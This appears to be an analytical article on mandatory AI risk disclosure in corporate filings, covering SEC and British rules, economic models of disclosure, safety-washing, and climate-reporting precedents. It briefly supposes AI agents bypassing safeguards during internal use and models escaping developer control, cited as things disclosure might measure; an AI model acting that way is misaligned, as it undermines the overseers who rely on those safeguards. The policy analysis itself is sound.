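# Mandatory AI Risk Disclosure in Corporate Reports: Changed Conduct or Safety-Washing

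## Corporate risk reports and what they must now say about AI

Mandatory AI risk disclosure is a legal duty for companies to publish descriptions of the risks of the artificial intelligence they build or use. Most current duties belong to securities law, the rules for companies that sell shares to the public, which lawmakers wrote to protect investors. It is disputed whether these duties also lead AI developers to manage the risks more carefully, or only to describe them better.

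### The filings and their readers

An annual report is a company's yearly account of its business, finances and prospects. In the United States, the name covers two documents. The first, Form 10-K, carries more legal weight, and listed companies file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. *Updating Form 10-K for fiscal year 2025 and other annual reporting* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, lists its main narrative parts as a description of the business, the "risk factors", and management's discussion of the year's results. Companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares must file within 60 days of their year-end, and smaller ones get 75 or 90 days. The second document, the "glossy", is a more readable report that companies send shareholders before the yearly meeting.

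A company files a Form 8-K to report important events that happen between periodic reports, such as a chief executive's departure or a serious cyberattack. The form is usually due within four business days. A prospectus is the document a company gives investors when it offers them shares. For a company that has been private, it is often the first detailed public account of the business.

Investors, analysts and lenders read these filings, and so do lawyers looking for grounds to sue. Journalists and researchers also use SEC documents to investigate supply chains and environmental wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

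Regulation S-K governs the prose in these filings, and Regulation S-X governs the financial statements, as Governance Intelligence explains in *Atkins launches review of Regulation S-K amid ongoing SEC reforms*. The prose is called narrative disclosure, and companies have wide freedom over what to stress in it and how precise to be. Nearly everything that companies now tell investors about AI risk takes this form.

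Risk factors first appeared in prospectuses, and in 2005 the SEC made them compulsory in annual reports too. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, voted for the change as a commissioner. He recalled in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival* (2026) that he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on the risks that most worried management. Risk sections at S&P 500 companies averaged nearly 14 pages in 2024, up from just over 12 in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). They grew even though Item 105 of Regulation S-K discourages generic risks and companies whose sections run past 15 pages have had to add a summary since 2020. Atkins said many companies kept the long version and put the summary on top. Their lawyers have a reason to prefer the long version, because a printed warning is a defense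 if shareholders later sue.

### What counts as material

Disclosure in securities filings depends on whether information is material. The usual test comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, which Atkins cites in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important or, in the Court's other phrasing, would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and how large its effect on the company would be.

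The balancing has an awkward result for AI, because the same flaw in the same model can be material at a small specialist developer and immaterial at a conglomerate. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance of an accident that would cost it $10 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, which is 4% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion and 0.05% for one that takes in $400 billion. The Court set no numerical threshold, and the expected loss doesn't settle a case by itself.

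Magnitude here also means magnitude for the company. Harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it costs shareholders money, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers, and shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $50 billion caused an accident that did a trillion dollars of damage to the public, the accident would count as a loss of at most $50 billion. Some European sustainability rules use a wider test, double materiality, under which a company's effects on people and the environment count in their own right. American securities law has no general equivalent.

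### Boilerplate, AI-washing and safety-washing

Three kinds of poor disclosure come up constantly in this field. The example sentences here are invented.

Boilerplate is text that could appear unchanged in almost any company's report, such as "Our use of artificial intelligence may expose us to legal, competitive and reputational harm." That sentence is true of a bank, an airline and a developer of frontier models, so a reader learns nothing about any of them from it.

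AI-washing is making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. "Our proprietary AI selects every holding in the fund" would be AI-washing if human analysts selected the holdings. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 in SEC penalties for claims of this type, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

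Safety-washing means statements or measurements that make a developer look safer than its conduct warrants. For example, a developer might say "Every model undergoes rigorous safety testing before release" when it does run the tests but has never decided what result would stop a release. Because every word of such a statement may be defensible, safety-washing is harder to catch than AI-washing, where an investigator can usually compare the claim with a fact.

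### Present duties in the United States and Britain

The SEC has no disclosure rule specific to AI. DLA Piper found no new disclosure requirements of any kind for annual reports on fiscal 2025. AI is covered by the general disclosure rules. A company must disclose a material AI risk among its risk factors, and if AI is changing its products or results, that belongs in the description of the business or the discussion of results.

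In June 2024, SEC staff explained how they interpret those duties, without creating new ones. According to EconoTimes, they said they would look at whether a company described risks specific to itself, described its current or planned uses of AI, and had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects.

A company can mislead investors by writing that a risk "may" occur when it already has. DLA Piper advises companies to check each year whether any of the risks they describe as hypothetical have occurred. For an AI developer, that would mean reviewing a sentence such as "our models could behave in unintended ways" after a model has done so. The firm also compared 217 annual reports from the second half of 2025 with filings from the same months of 2024 and found a significant increase in AI risk factors. This is evidence that companies write about AI without a special rule, but it doesn't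 show how good their disclosures are.

British law similarly requires large companies to describe the "principal risks and uncertainties" they face. Under the Companies Act 2006, this description goes in the strategic report, a part of the annual report meant to help shareholders judge how well the directors have done their duty to promote the company's success. The Act has no separate heading for AI, so directors decide whether to include it among the principal risks, and the word "principal" suggests a short list. Unlike the American duty, the British one covers large private companies as well as listed ones, and anyone can read the accounts they file on the public register.

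### The Advisory Committee's proposal and the reply

The most developed American proposal for AI disclosure came on December 4, 2025, from the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act to advise the agency. The committee complained of "uneven and inconsistent" disclosure. According to its figures, reported in Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 60% of S&P 500 companies regard AI as a material risk, 40% provide AI-related disclosures and 15% disclose anything about board oversight of AI. The first two figures seem to conflict, since a company that considers a risk material is supposed to disclose it. They probably count different things, so they are a weak basis for estimating how many companies disclose nothing about AI.

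The committee recommended that the SEC require companies to do the following:

- Define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", either in their own words or by adopting an existing official definition.
- Disclose how the board oversees the deployment of AI, if it does.
- Report separately on AI in their internal operations (layoffs and cybersecurity, for instance) and in what they sell to consumers.

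Companies would fit all this into existing parts of Regulation S-K, after a transition of up to a year.

It is unclear how far the last item depends on materiality. The discussion draft, which Ervine quotes in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), would always require companies to report how they deploy AI, but would require them to report the effects only if those are material. Crowell & Moring summarize the recommendation as though materiality limited both. Anyone using the text for a rule should settle this first. If the limit covers only effects, every listed company has to write something about AI, which encourages boilerplate, but if it also covers deployment, a company can decide that it has nothing to report.

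The committee's omissions matter more for AI safety. The committee looked at how AI affects the companies that deploy it, and none of its three items covers dangerous capabilities, safety test results, or harm to people who are neither customers nor staff. A frontier developer could comply in full by defining AI, naming a board committee and describing its own use of coding assistants.

The committee adopted the recommendation by 14 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). According to Ervine, one member, John Gulliver, had objected that the recommendation would add requirements just as the SEC was trying to streamline them. Commissioner Hester Peirce doubted that the SEC should "force conformity" on industries that use AI in different ways.

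SEC chairman Atkins argued in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) that investors can rely on existing rules. He said the SEC should "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing'" because rules based on materiality already cover AI's effect on results, its risks and its place in the business model. He also argued that disclosure checklists only ever expand.

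This is correct as a statement of the law, but it does little to address the committee's complaint that companies answer the existing questions in ways investors cannot compare. The history of risk factors also gives the chairman little support. They are a principles-based requirement resting on materiality, and ten weeks later Atkins himself described the resulting disclosures as "written by lawyers for lawyers". The same history weakens the case for prescriptive rules, since the specific instruction the SEC added in 2020 mostly produced extra pages.

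### The push for shorter filings

Since then the SEC has moved toward requiring less disclosure from companies. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of all of Regulation S-K, which he said had grown from the size of a gym locker to that of an AI data center (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). In February he suggested two ways to shorten risk factors. One was a safe harbor protecting companies from lawsuits over omitted risks that are common to most businesses. The other was a shared list of general risks, published outside the annual report, that companies could refer to. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) noted that neither idea was yet a formal rulemaking.

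Investors who commented were wary of the shared list. The California pension fund CalPERS agreed that boilerplate is useless to it but opposed the list, Bloomberg Law reported. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, argued that when many companies share a risk, investors benefit most from learning how a particular company is exposed and what it plans to do. That objection seems right for AI. If the list included "AI systems may be misused," a frontier developer could point to that entry without describing its own exposure or plans.

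The formal proposals that followed dealt with other parts of the system:

- In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. This was still only a proposal in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) appeared.
- Also in May, it proposed to extend lighter disclosure to about 81% of public companies. The threshold for the most demanding category would rise to $2 billion, and newly listed companies would get a five-year "on-ramp", according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026).
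- In September it proposed to drop the glossy annual report, on the ground that the 10-K already contains the financial information, and to rescind the federal rule that makes companies circulate shareholders' proposals. Investors have used such proposals to press large technology companies for reports on AI risk.
- In November it proposed to cut disclosure of executive pay. Existing requirements stay in force in the meantime, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) stresses.

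None of these would remove the duty to disclose a material AI risk. They do make a new AI-specific rule from this SEC improbable.

The agency's enforcement director, David Woodcock, meanwhile said on October 30, 2026 that it was examining AI companies' disclosures under the present rules, as Prentice reported in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (2026). The examination came as investors feared an AI bubble fed by circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. The agency's concern is accurate information for people buying shares, so its inquiry could easily miss a safety problem that didn't threaten the share price.

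### Which developers the rules reach

Securities disclosure duties depend on whether a company's shares are publicly traded, regardless of what its technology can do. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta are listed, so they file 10-Ks and 8-Ks and must report whatever is material to the whole company, which also sells products such as advertising or office software. These companies are so large that a serious problem with one AI model may not be material.

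Developers that seek a listing come under the rules when they publish a prospectus. Two large offerings in 2026 brought in more AI developers. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, followed on November 19, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). AI models are Anthropic's main business, so a serious failure in one is much more likely to be material to Anthropic than to Alphabet.

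A developer that stays private generally files none of these documents in the United States. It must not defraud investors, but it can tell them about its risks in confidence. Anthropic was in that position until its offering, although it had been training some of the most capable models in the world for years. A government that wants risk reports from every frontier developer therefore cannot rely on the 10-K alone. It has to tie the reporting requirement to training frontier models, as some American states have begun to do.

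## How a published report could change a developer's decisions

A disclosure rule makes a company write about its AI risks. Somebody has to respond to what the company writes, or managers have to expect a response, for the rule to also make the company test its models harder or delay a release. *Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2021), a review of research on companies' social and environmental reports, describes this as a feedback loop. Investors, business customers, staff, regulators, courts and rivals might respond. Managers may also learn something from compiling the report, even if nobody outside the company reads it.

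### Investors and business customers

Investors influence a developer mainly through its cost of capital, the return they require for funding it. Suppose a report of weak safety testing raised that cost from 10% to 12%. A data center that would return 11% would no longer be worth building, and managers could avoid losing the project by improving the tests. Shareholders can also vote, sell or sue. *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool* (Georgiev, 2026) treats these actions as a separate channel from prices.

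The price route works only if investors learn something new from the report and believe it, and if the weakness threatens the developer's own earnings by more than the repair would cost. But cheaper capital encourages investment of every kind, as Christensen and colleagues point out, so a developer that got a lower rate by being safer could spend the savings on training larger models sooner.

Evidence that stock markets price AI safety is thin. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and tested whether shares more exposed to each type of news earned different returns. Only exposure to misinformation news made a reliable difference, and the misinformation series peaked mostly on news about AI policy. The articles yielded no usable series for the safety and failures of AI systems, so Shen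 could not test that category. Even a null result would not have shown that markets ignore safety, because the method detects extra returns that compensate investors for risks common to many companies, and a flaw at one developer can lower its share price without producing such returns.

Business customers pay a developer directly and may be able to switch to a competitor. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which a provider sells access to its model and other firms build products on it. Both the provider and these firms can spend on safety, but accidents neither make the provider liable nor directly damage its reputation. Such a provider recovers its safety spending only through what customers pay, so it will spend too little if they pay for less than the full benefit.

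A good report could raise what customers are willing to pay, if they can compare it with a competitor's and switch. Even then, they would pay only for the safety they need themselves. A bank that licenses a coding model will pay for fewer data leaks, but it has little reason to pay for a lower chance that a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack.

### Staff, regulators and courts

Christensen and colleagues suggest that responsible conduct can make employees more loyal and perhaps willing to work for less. By the same reasoning, a developer whose report alarmed applicants would have to pay more to hire them, if they had other offers and the report contained something they didn't know. Safety researchers already inside the company usually know more than its annual report contains, but they can quote a published commitment, such as "We do not release a model until an outside team has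 tested it," to a manager who wants to skip the outside testing.

Regulators and courts can punish a company for a false report, and regulators can use a true one to decide which companies to inspect. Georgiev adds that the disclosure process makes lawyers, auditors and underwriters monitors of the company. These mechanisms require claims specific enough to be false and someone who will check them. Checking can be weak even for plain facts. American companies must report certain environmental sanctions in their SEC filings, yet Peters and Romi, cited by Christensen and colleagues, found that companies had not complied in 72% of the cases examined. An environmental fine has an amount and a date, so it is much easier to check than a claim about how thoroughly a company evaluates its models.

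### Rivals

Reports let companies compare themselves with one another. A developer might copy a better testing method or fix a practice that makes it look worse than its peers. Studies of greenhouse-gas reporting have found emissions cuts consistent with this kind of comparison. Christensen and colleagues expect comparison to work best within a single industry and when companies report their processes as well as their results. If a rival reports only that it "found no severe risks", a developer can't learn how the rival tested for them.

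A frontier developer's safety report can also reveal its progress to competitors, though. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement warned defenders, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic had built. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem with two laboratories. The first has verified evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. If it does, the second infers that the first may be ahead and decides whether to speed up its own research.

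The first laboratory publishes if the cost of preparing the warning is below *b* − *Kx*, where *b* is its benefit from publishing (mostly that defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would also harm it), *x* is the added chance that the rival speeds up, and *K* is its loss if that happens. A laboratory with a valuable lead has a larger *K*. In an example with invented numbers, *b* = 10 and *x* = 0.5. A laboratory with little lead (*K* = 4) then publishes if preparation costs less than 8, while one with a large lead (*K* = 12) publishes only if it costs less than 4. The most advanced laboratories, whose findings probably matter most, therefore publish less often.

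Mandatory disclosure would stop leading laboratories from withholding warnings about hazards, but it might also prompt rivals to speed up. Under voluntary reporting, a rival discounts each warning as a sign that the publisher is ahead, because it knows that leaders tend to keep quiet. If every laboratory had to publish, the rival would have no reason to discount warnings, and in Ding's model it would speed up whenever leaders made up a large enough share of the laboratories finding hazards. Adding a narrower confidential channel can sharply reduce how often each public warning prompts a rival to speed up, which is a reason to send the most revealing findings to a regulator rather than publish them. The model is theoretical, and Ding notes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

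### Managers who have to find out

Having to report can change a company before anyone reads the report. Georgiev argues that insiders know what they would have to disclose, and that compiling the report improves managers' awareness and gives the board better information. When the American government made chemical companies disclose toxic pollution, some cut it before the public or the press reacted, according to Weil, Graham and Fung's *Targeting Transparency* (2013).

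A disclosure rule could require an AI developer to report a fact it has never collected, such as how often its AI agents bypassed a safeguard during internal use. Its staff would have to define a bypass, search the logs and take a number to the board. A general instruction to "discuss the risks of AI agents" doesn't require this work, because a lawyer can comply without asking an engineer anything.

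Disclosure rules can also discourage oversight. Georgiev describes how American companies must report on a line of business separately if their top decision-maker oversees its finances, which tempts some to keep the chief executive away from a business they would rather not discuss. A duty to report *known* hazards could likewise give a developer a reason not to look for others. Requiring companies to list the tests they did not run can reduce this temptation.

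### Why silence may not count as bad news

One argument implies that developers would disclose their risks without a mandate. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published it in 1981, and economists call it unravelling. Suppose five developers have hidden flaws that will cost them $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million. If all five say nothing, investors assume the average, $30 million, for each. The two best developers gain by revealing their true figures. The average among the silent then rises to $40 million, so the $30 million developer discloses too. That raises the average to $45 million, so the $40 million developer does the same. Only the worst developer stays silent, and investors know that its flaws will cost $50 million.

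According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), this requires that disclosure costs nothing, that readers know the company has the information, and that they treat silence with suspicion. The information also has to be verifiable, or the worst developer could claim to be the best. All four assumptions are hard to satisfy in AI safety.

The most familiar obstacle to disclosure is its cost, since publishing a dangerous capability can help attackers as well as rivals. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that cost alone needn't stop unravelling. If silence might conceal an enormous loss, investors value silent companies so low that even a fairly costly disclosure is worthwhile. AI's worst outcomes are extreme, but the losses would fall largely on outsiders, so investors have less reason than the public to fear them.

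A more serious obstacle is that readers don't know what a developer has tested. If a report omits a model's ability to help design a pathogen, for example, readers can't tell whether the developer found a problem or never tested for one. A developer with a bad result can therefore leave it out and look the same as one that has no result.

Readers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants with private information disclosed it only when it was favorable, much as the theory predicts. But many of the participants who received the disclosures were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Investors get that kind of feedback on quarterly earnings but very little on rare, severe accidents.

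Companies can usually avoid both full disclosure and silence by writing something vague. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of British annual reports, found that 41.2% of the 2025 reports mentioned AI as a risk. Only 4.3% of all the 2025 reports both explained how the harm could arise and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. About nine in ten of the reports that mention AI risk therefore lack that detail, so a weak developer's vague paragraph doesn't stand out.

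These failures are the main economic case for compulsory disclosure, but a mandate doesn't fix all of them. Requiring a company to state whether it ran a test doesn't by itself make the answer verifiable or the reader suspicious.

### Whether anyone will use the information

Even an accurate, specific report has no effect if nobody acts on it. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied 18 "targeted transparency" policies, in which a government makes companies or public bodies publish information to advance a particular policy goal. Their cases included corporate accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. They think the approach can improve markets and public debate, but they found that it often fails or backfires.

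In their later article, Weil and colleagues describe a demanding "action cycle" that disclosure must complete to succeed. People have to see the information, understand it and use it in a choice they were already making. The company then has to notice that choice and respond as the policy intended. A hygiene grade on a restaurant door fits the cycle because diners see it before going in, and the owner notices when they go elsewhere. A paragraph about model evaluations deep in a Form 10-K has no comparable point at which people would use it.

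In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reject mandated disclosure altogether. They argue that failure is inherent because success requires lawmakers, companies and readers each to get through a long series of unlikely steps. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) adds that disclosures compete for attention. The US consumer finance regulator carefully tested and simplified its mortgage form, but that form is one of at least 50 a borrower receives at closing. In his view, experts who digest information for the public don't solve the problem, since they mostly replace mandated disclosure and don't need it for their work.

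The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replied that the two critics overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. The critics' main examples also concern lay people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a loan, an operation or a contract, whereas securities filings have professional readers. When mining companies had to report safety problems on Form 8-K, financial institutions made about half of the downloads of those filings and news media about a quarter, according to research that Christensen and colleagues cite. Georgiev points out that investors who never open a filing still benefit when investors who read it move the price. Outside experts would also find it hard to assess AI safety without the developer's help, because they can't examine an unreleased model or an internal incident log unless the company lets them.

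The complaint about overload is therefore weak for annual reports. The complaint about the long chain of steps is stronger, and Hess (2019), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that corporate social and environmental reporting has to face the same question. Supporters of targeted transparency partly concede this second complaint. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for other tools when no agreed measure exists, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when the agency lacks the capacity to run the system. No agreed measure exists for how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon or to escape its developer's control. Supporters who apply these conditions to prose about such risks would therefore predict roughly what critics would. They disagree more about disclosure of things a company can count or confirm, such as incidents or completed tests.

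### Harm to others and double materiality

Professional readers can handle the volume of information in securities disclosures, but they are mostly paid to earn returns. A fund manager who learns that a developer's model endangers the public has a financial reason to act only if the danger will cost the developer money. Some would act anyway, but *Is sunlight the best disinfectant?* (2025), the European Corporate Governance Institute's account of a lecture by the accounting scholar Christian Leuz, reports survey data in which only a minority of asset managers would accept lower returns for environmental or social benefits. Leuz and two co-authors priced the damage from companies' reported carbon emissions at an average of 44% of operating profits, which shows that companies can disclose large harms while others bear the cost.

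Funds that own shares across the whole market are a partial exception. If an AI-enabled attack crippled banks or power companies, such a fund would lose money on those shares, however little the developer had to pay. This gives the fund a financial reason to want safer models, but only to prevent harm that would lower share prices, and the fund also profits if the developer grows quickly.

Double materiality, which also counts a company's effects on the world, would change what the developer has to write. Georgiev explains that under the EU's sustainability standards, those effects include both actual and potential ones, over three time horizons, including effects that arise through the company's suppliers and customers. Under a test like this, a developer could not leave out a severe misuse risk just because it would probably never be held liable. The report would then be more useful to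 legislators, journalists and the people at risk.

A published report would not make the developer pay for the harm, so its effect depends on whether its readers can apply pressure. According to Christensen and colleagues, the standards must be specific and enforced, the poor performers must not already be disclosing voluntarily, and the people who could apply pressure must understand the information and be able to use it. In one successful case from Leuz's lecture, American states made drilling companies disclose their fracking chemicals, and local communities used the information to press for cleaner practice. The future victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack could hardly organize in this way because, unlike people who live beside a well, they don't know that they are the ones at risk.

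Christensen and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where the United States gave a regulator wide powers over airlines rather than making them publish safety data and leaving passengers to choose among them. They doubt that disclosure could have replaced those powers at reasonable cost in such a complex field.

### What the cheapest response would be

Georgiev observes that many decisions about what is "material" really come from weighing the costs of disclosure against the risk of liability. A small example with invented figures shows where this calculation can lead. A developer has found a weakness in a model it sells and must publish a safety report. It can fix the weakness, admit it, or publish reassurances instead.

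| Response | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real safety work | $50m of work, less $10m of the developer's own losses avoided | $40m |
| Honest admission of the weakness | 20% chance that readers react × $300m lost if they do | $60m |
| Reassuring text | $1m of drafting + 5% chance of a $100m penalty | $6m |

The developer publishes the reassuring text because it costs far less. For penalties alone to make safety work the cheapest option, $1m + 0.05*P* must exceed $40m, which requires a penalty *P* of more than $780m. If the government caught half of all misleading reports instead of one in twenty, a penalty above $78m would be enough, so better detection can replace a very large increase in fines.

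Penalties for misleading text are not enough to make a developer repair a weakness if readers are indifferent. If the chance that readers react to an admission is 10% rather than 20%, admitting the weakness costs $30 million, which is less than repairing it. A developer facing a heavy enough penalty for misleading text would then disclose the weakness honestly and leave it in place. With these figures, repairing the weakness is cheaper than admitting it only if the chance of a reaction exceeds about 13%.

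More suspicious readers would also help. If the reassuring text itself had a 12% chance of causing the same $300 million reaction, its expected cost would rise from $6 million to $42 million, and the developer would do the safety work with no change in the penalty. The unravelling argument assumes that readers are suspicious of reassuring text in this way.

The table does not include harm to outsiders. Even if the repair also spared the public $500 million in expected harm, the developer would rank its options the same way, because it pays for none of that harm. If the law made the developer pay for a little over $34 million of it, safety work would become the cheapest choice even with the original penalty. Another advantage of liability for the harm is that nobody has to prove the report was misleading.

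The example leaves out several things. A carefully drafted reassurance may be literally true, in which case the chance of a penalty is close to zero and its size hardly matters. A developer can also admit a weakness while repairing it, which might soften the reaction. The example treats the company as one person, but an executive whose bonus depends on a launch may weigh the options differently from a safety researcher or a director. A real penalty can't exceed what the company can pay, and investigators may start looking only after an accident. The table also covers only a developer that already knows about the weakness, so it omits any benefit from a rule that forces the company to test for one.

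## Choosing figures or narrative: the record of climate disclosure

Governments have required companies to disclose climate information both as figures in a fixed unit and as descriptions of risk in their own words. Factories and power stations in many countries also report their emissions to environmental regulators, so researchers can often check whether a company's conduct changed along with its annual report. No such record exists for AI risk, which makes climate the most useful precedent for choosing between figures and narrative.

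Companies report greenhouse gases in tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 emissions come from the rest of its supply chain and its customers' use of its products. The GHG Protocol is the common framework for calculating these emissions, according to *Corporate Carbon Accounting* (Glenk, 2025), a review of current practice.

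### Emissions totals in British annual reports

Since 2013, listed British companies have had to state their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in the annual report, along with a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in the EU between 2009 and 2018. Its Scope 1 figures came from the EU's carbon trading register, where accredited outsiders verify the figures for each plant, so the comparison didn't depend on what companies wrote in their annual reports. The study left out power producers because Britain also raised the carbon price for them in 2013.

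The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group. Emissions per unit of production cost fell by about 13%, so the companies were not simply producing less. Their gross margins didn't change significantly.

An effect of that size is surprising, because the register had already made every plant's emissions public. The new duty only required each company to add up its plants' emissions and print the total where shareholders would see it. More than two-thirds of the British companies were also already giving emissions data to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme. Downar and colleagues think the printed total works as a "pillory", because managers expect customers, staff and investors to hold a high figure against them and want to show a lower one next year.

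I would not lean hard on the exact number.

The estimate rests on 24 companies, which emitted less than the companies they were compared with (a median of about 47,000 tonnes a year, against 159,000). Downar and colleagues' 2020 draft of the same paper reported a fall of 14–18% and a 9% rise in production costs, but the rise in costs was no longer significant in the published version. The 2013 regulations also introduced other environmental and social reporting, which may have contributed to the fall.

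Companies with many plants, several lines of business and more of their emissions abroad cut emissions less than simpler ones. If the same holds for AI, disclosing a group-wide figure would change conduct less at a conglomerate such as Alphabet than at a company that mainly builds models.

### Publishing figures or only measuring them

In the United States, companies had to measure emissions for two years before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published any results. The EPA began its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in 2010 with more than 6,200 industrial facilities, which produced about half of the country's emissions. It released the first data in January 2012.

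Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American facilities with Canadian ones, which had been publishing emissions since 2004. The main analysis used 14,713 yearly records from 2010 to 2013, about 90% of them American, and excluded power plants. After publication, emissions at the American facilities fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Their owners' capital spending also rose by 2.5% of assets relative to Canadian companies, as one would expect if they were buying cleaner equipment.

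Tomar found no significant fall in emissions while facilities were reporting only to the EPA. This result is less secure than the main one because most American facilities had no emissions data from before 2010, so Tomar estimated their earlier emissions from carbon monoxide, which burning fuel also produces. When Tomar checked the estimates against real figures, they explained 42% of the variation.

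Still, on Tomar's evidence, neither measurement nor confidential reporting did much by itself, which is a reason to be cautious about AI rules that would rely on either. But the EPA was gathering data for possible future policy, and developers might respond differently if a regulator used their confidential reports to question them individually.

Much of the effect seems to have come from facilities comparing themselves with one another. Because publication was delayed, a plant manager in 2012 could look up rivals' emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Facilities that looked carbon-intensive beside their local rivals in the 2010 data made larger cuts in 2012, but their ranking in the unpublished 2011 data did not predict the cuts. If dirty plants had merely been catching up for other reasons, the 2011 ranking should have been the better predictor.

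The spread of emissions within an industry also narrowed by 20% or 31%, depending on the measure. The published data were detailed enough to learn from, often listing individual boilers and furnaces with the fuels they burned.

Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the public. Cuts were about 5% larger in states whose senators had supported climate legislation, which suggests that managers were trying to prevent stricter rules. This is only a correlation, since companies choose where to build. If that explanation is right, disclosure worked partly because managers feared stricter rules might follow, and the same requirement would achieve less where they had no such fear.

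### Moving the problem outside the figure

A company can improve a reported figure by moving the activity somewhere the figure doesn't cover. Downar and colleagues point out that a factory can shut its own generator and buy electricity instead, which turns Scope 1 emissions into Scope 2. The register they used covered only Europe, so they couldn't rule out that companies had moved activity to plants elsewhere.

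Tomar found evidence that offshoring did not explain the cuts. They were concentrated in industries that are hard to relocate, such as cement, whereas offshoring would have produced the largest cuts in industries that move easily. Tomar excluded American power plants. Yang, Muller and Liang studied these and found that plants under the reporting program cut emissions by about 7%, but that companies owning both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted some emissions to the plants that didn't report.

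A figure can leave out most of the harm even if nobody manipulates it. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that Scope 3 emissions average 11.4 times Scopes 1 and 2 combined. An AI developer's equivalent of Scope 3 would include what customers do with its models and what other people do with any model whose weights it has released.

France required climate disclosure from investors rather than polluters. From January 2016, Article 173 of its energy transition law made insurers, pension funds and asset managers report their exposure to climate risk and their efforts to limit climate change. Banks were exempt. Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021), in *Showing off cleaner hands*, used central bank records of who held 15,523 stocks and bonds issued by fossil-fuel companies between late 2013 and September 2019. They compared the French investors covered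 by the law with French banks and with financial institutions elsewhere in the euro area.

The French investors' holdings fell by 39%, or about €28 billion, relative to the comparison group. The effect was roughly twice as large for companies that mainly exploited coal and unconventional fuels as for conventional oil and gas companies.

This is by far the largest effect in the climate studies, and probably the least informative about harm. Selling a coal company's bond is easier than rebuilding a cement works. Another investor has to buy the bond, and the coal company can carry on as before unless raising new money becomes harder. Over the period, fossil-fuel holdings across all euro-area financial institutions rose from €377 billion to €488 billion at market prices.

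The French law doesn't fit neatly under figures or narrative either, because investors could choose their own methods or explain why they had not reported an item. *Taking climate-related disclosure to the next level* (Hilke, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) concluded that three years of the requirements had produced "mixed results". Anyone can check whether a fund owns shares in a coal company, and campaigners were already doing so. Investors may have responded more to those checks than to the elaborate measures in their own reports.

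### Narrative duties in the United States and Europe

The SEC's 2010 climate guidance explained how its existing rules applied to climate change. Companies were to consider the effects of new laws, international agreements, changes in demand and physical damage, and to disclose whatever was material. The guidance did not require any particular figures or a common format. SEC staff took much the same approach to AI in 2024.

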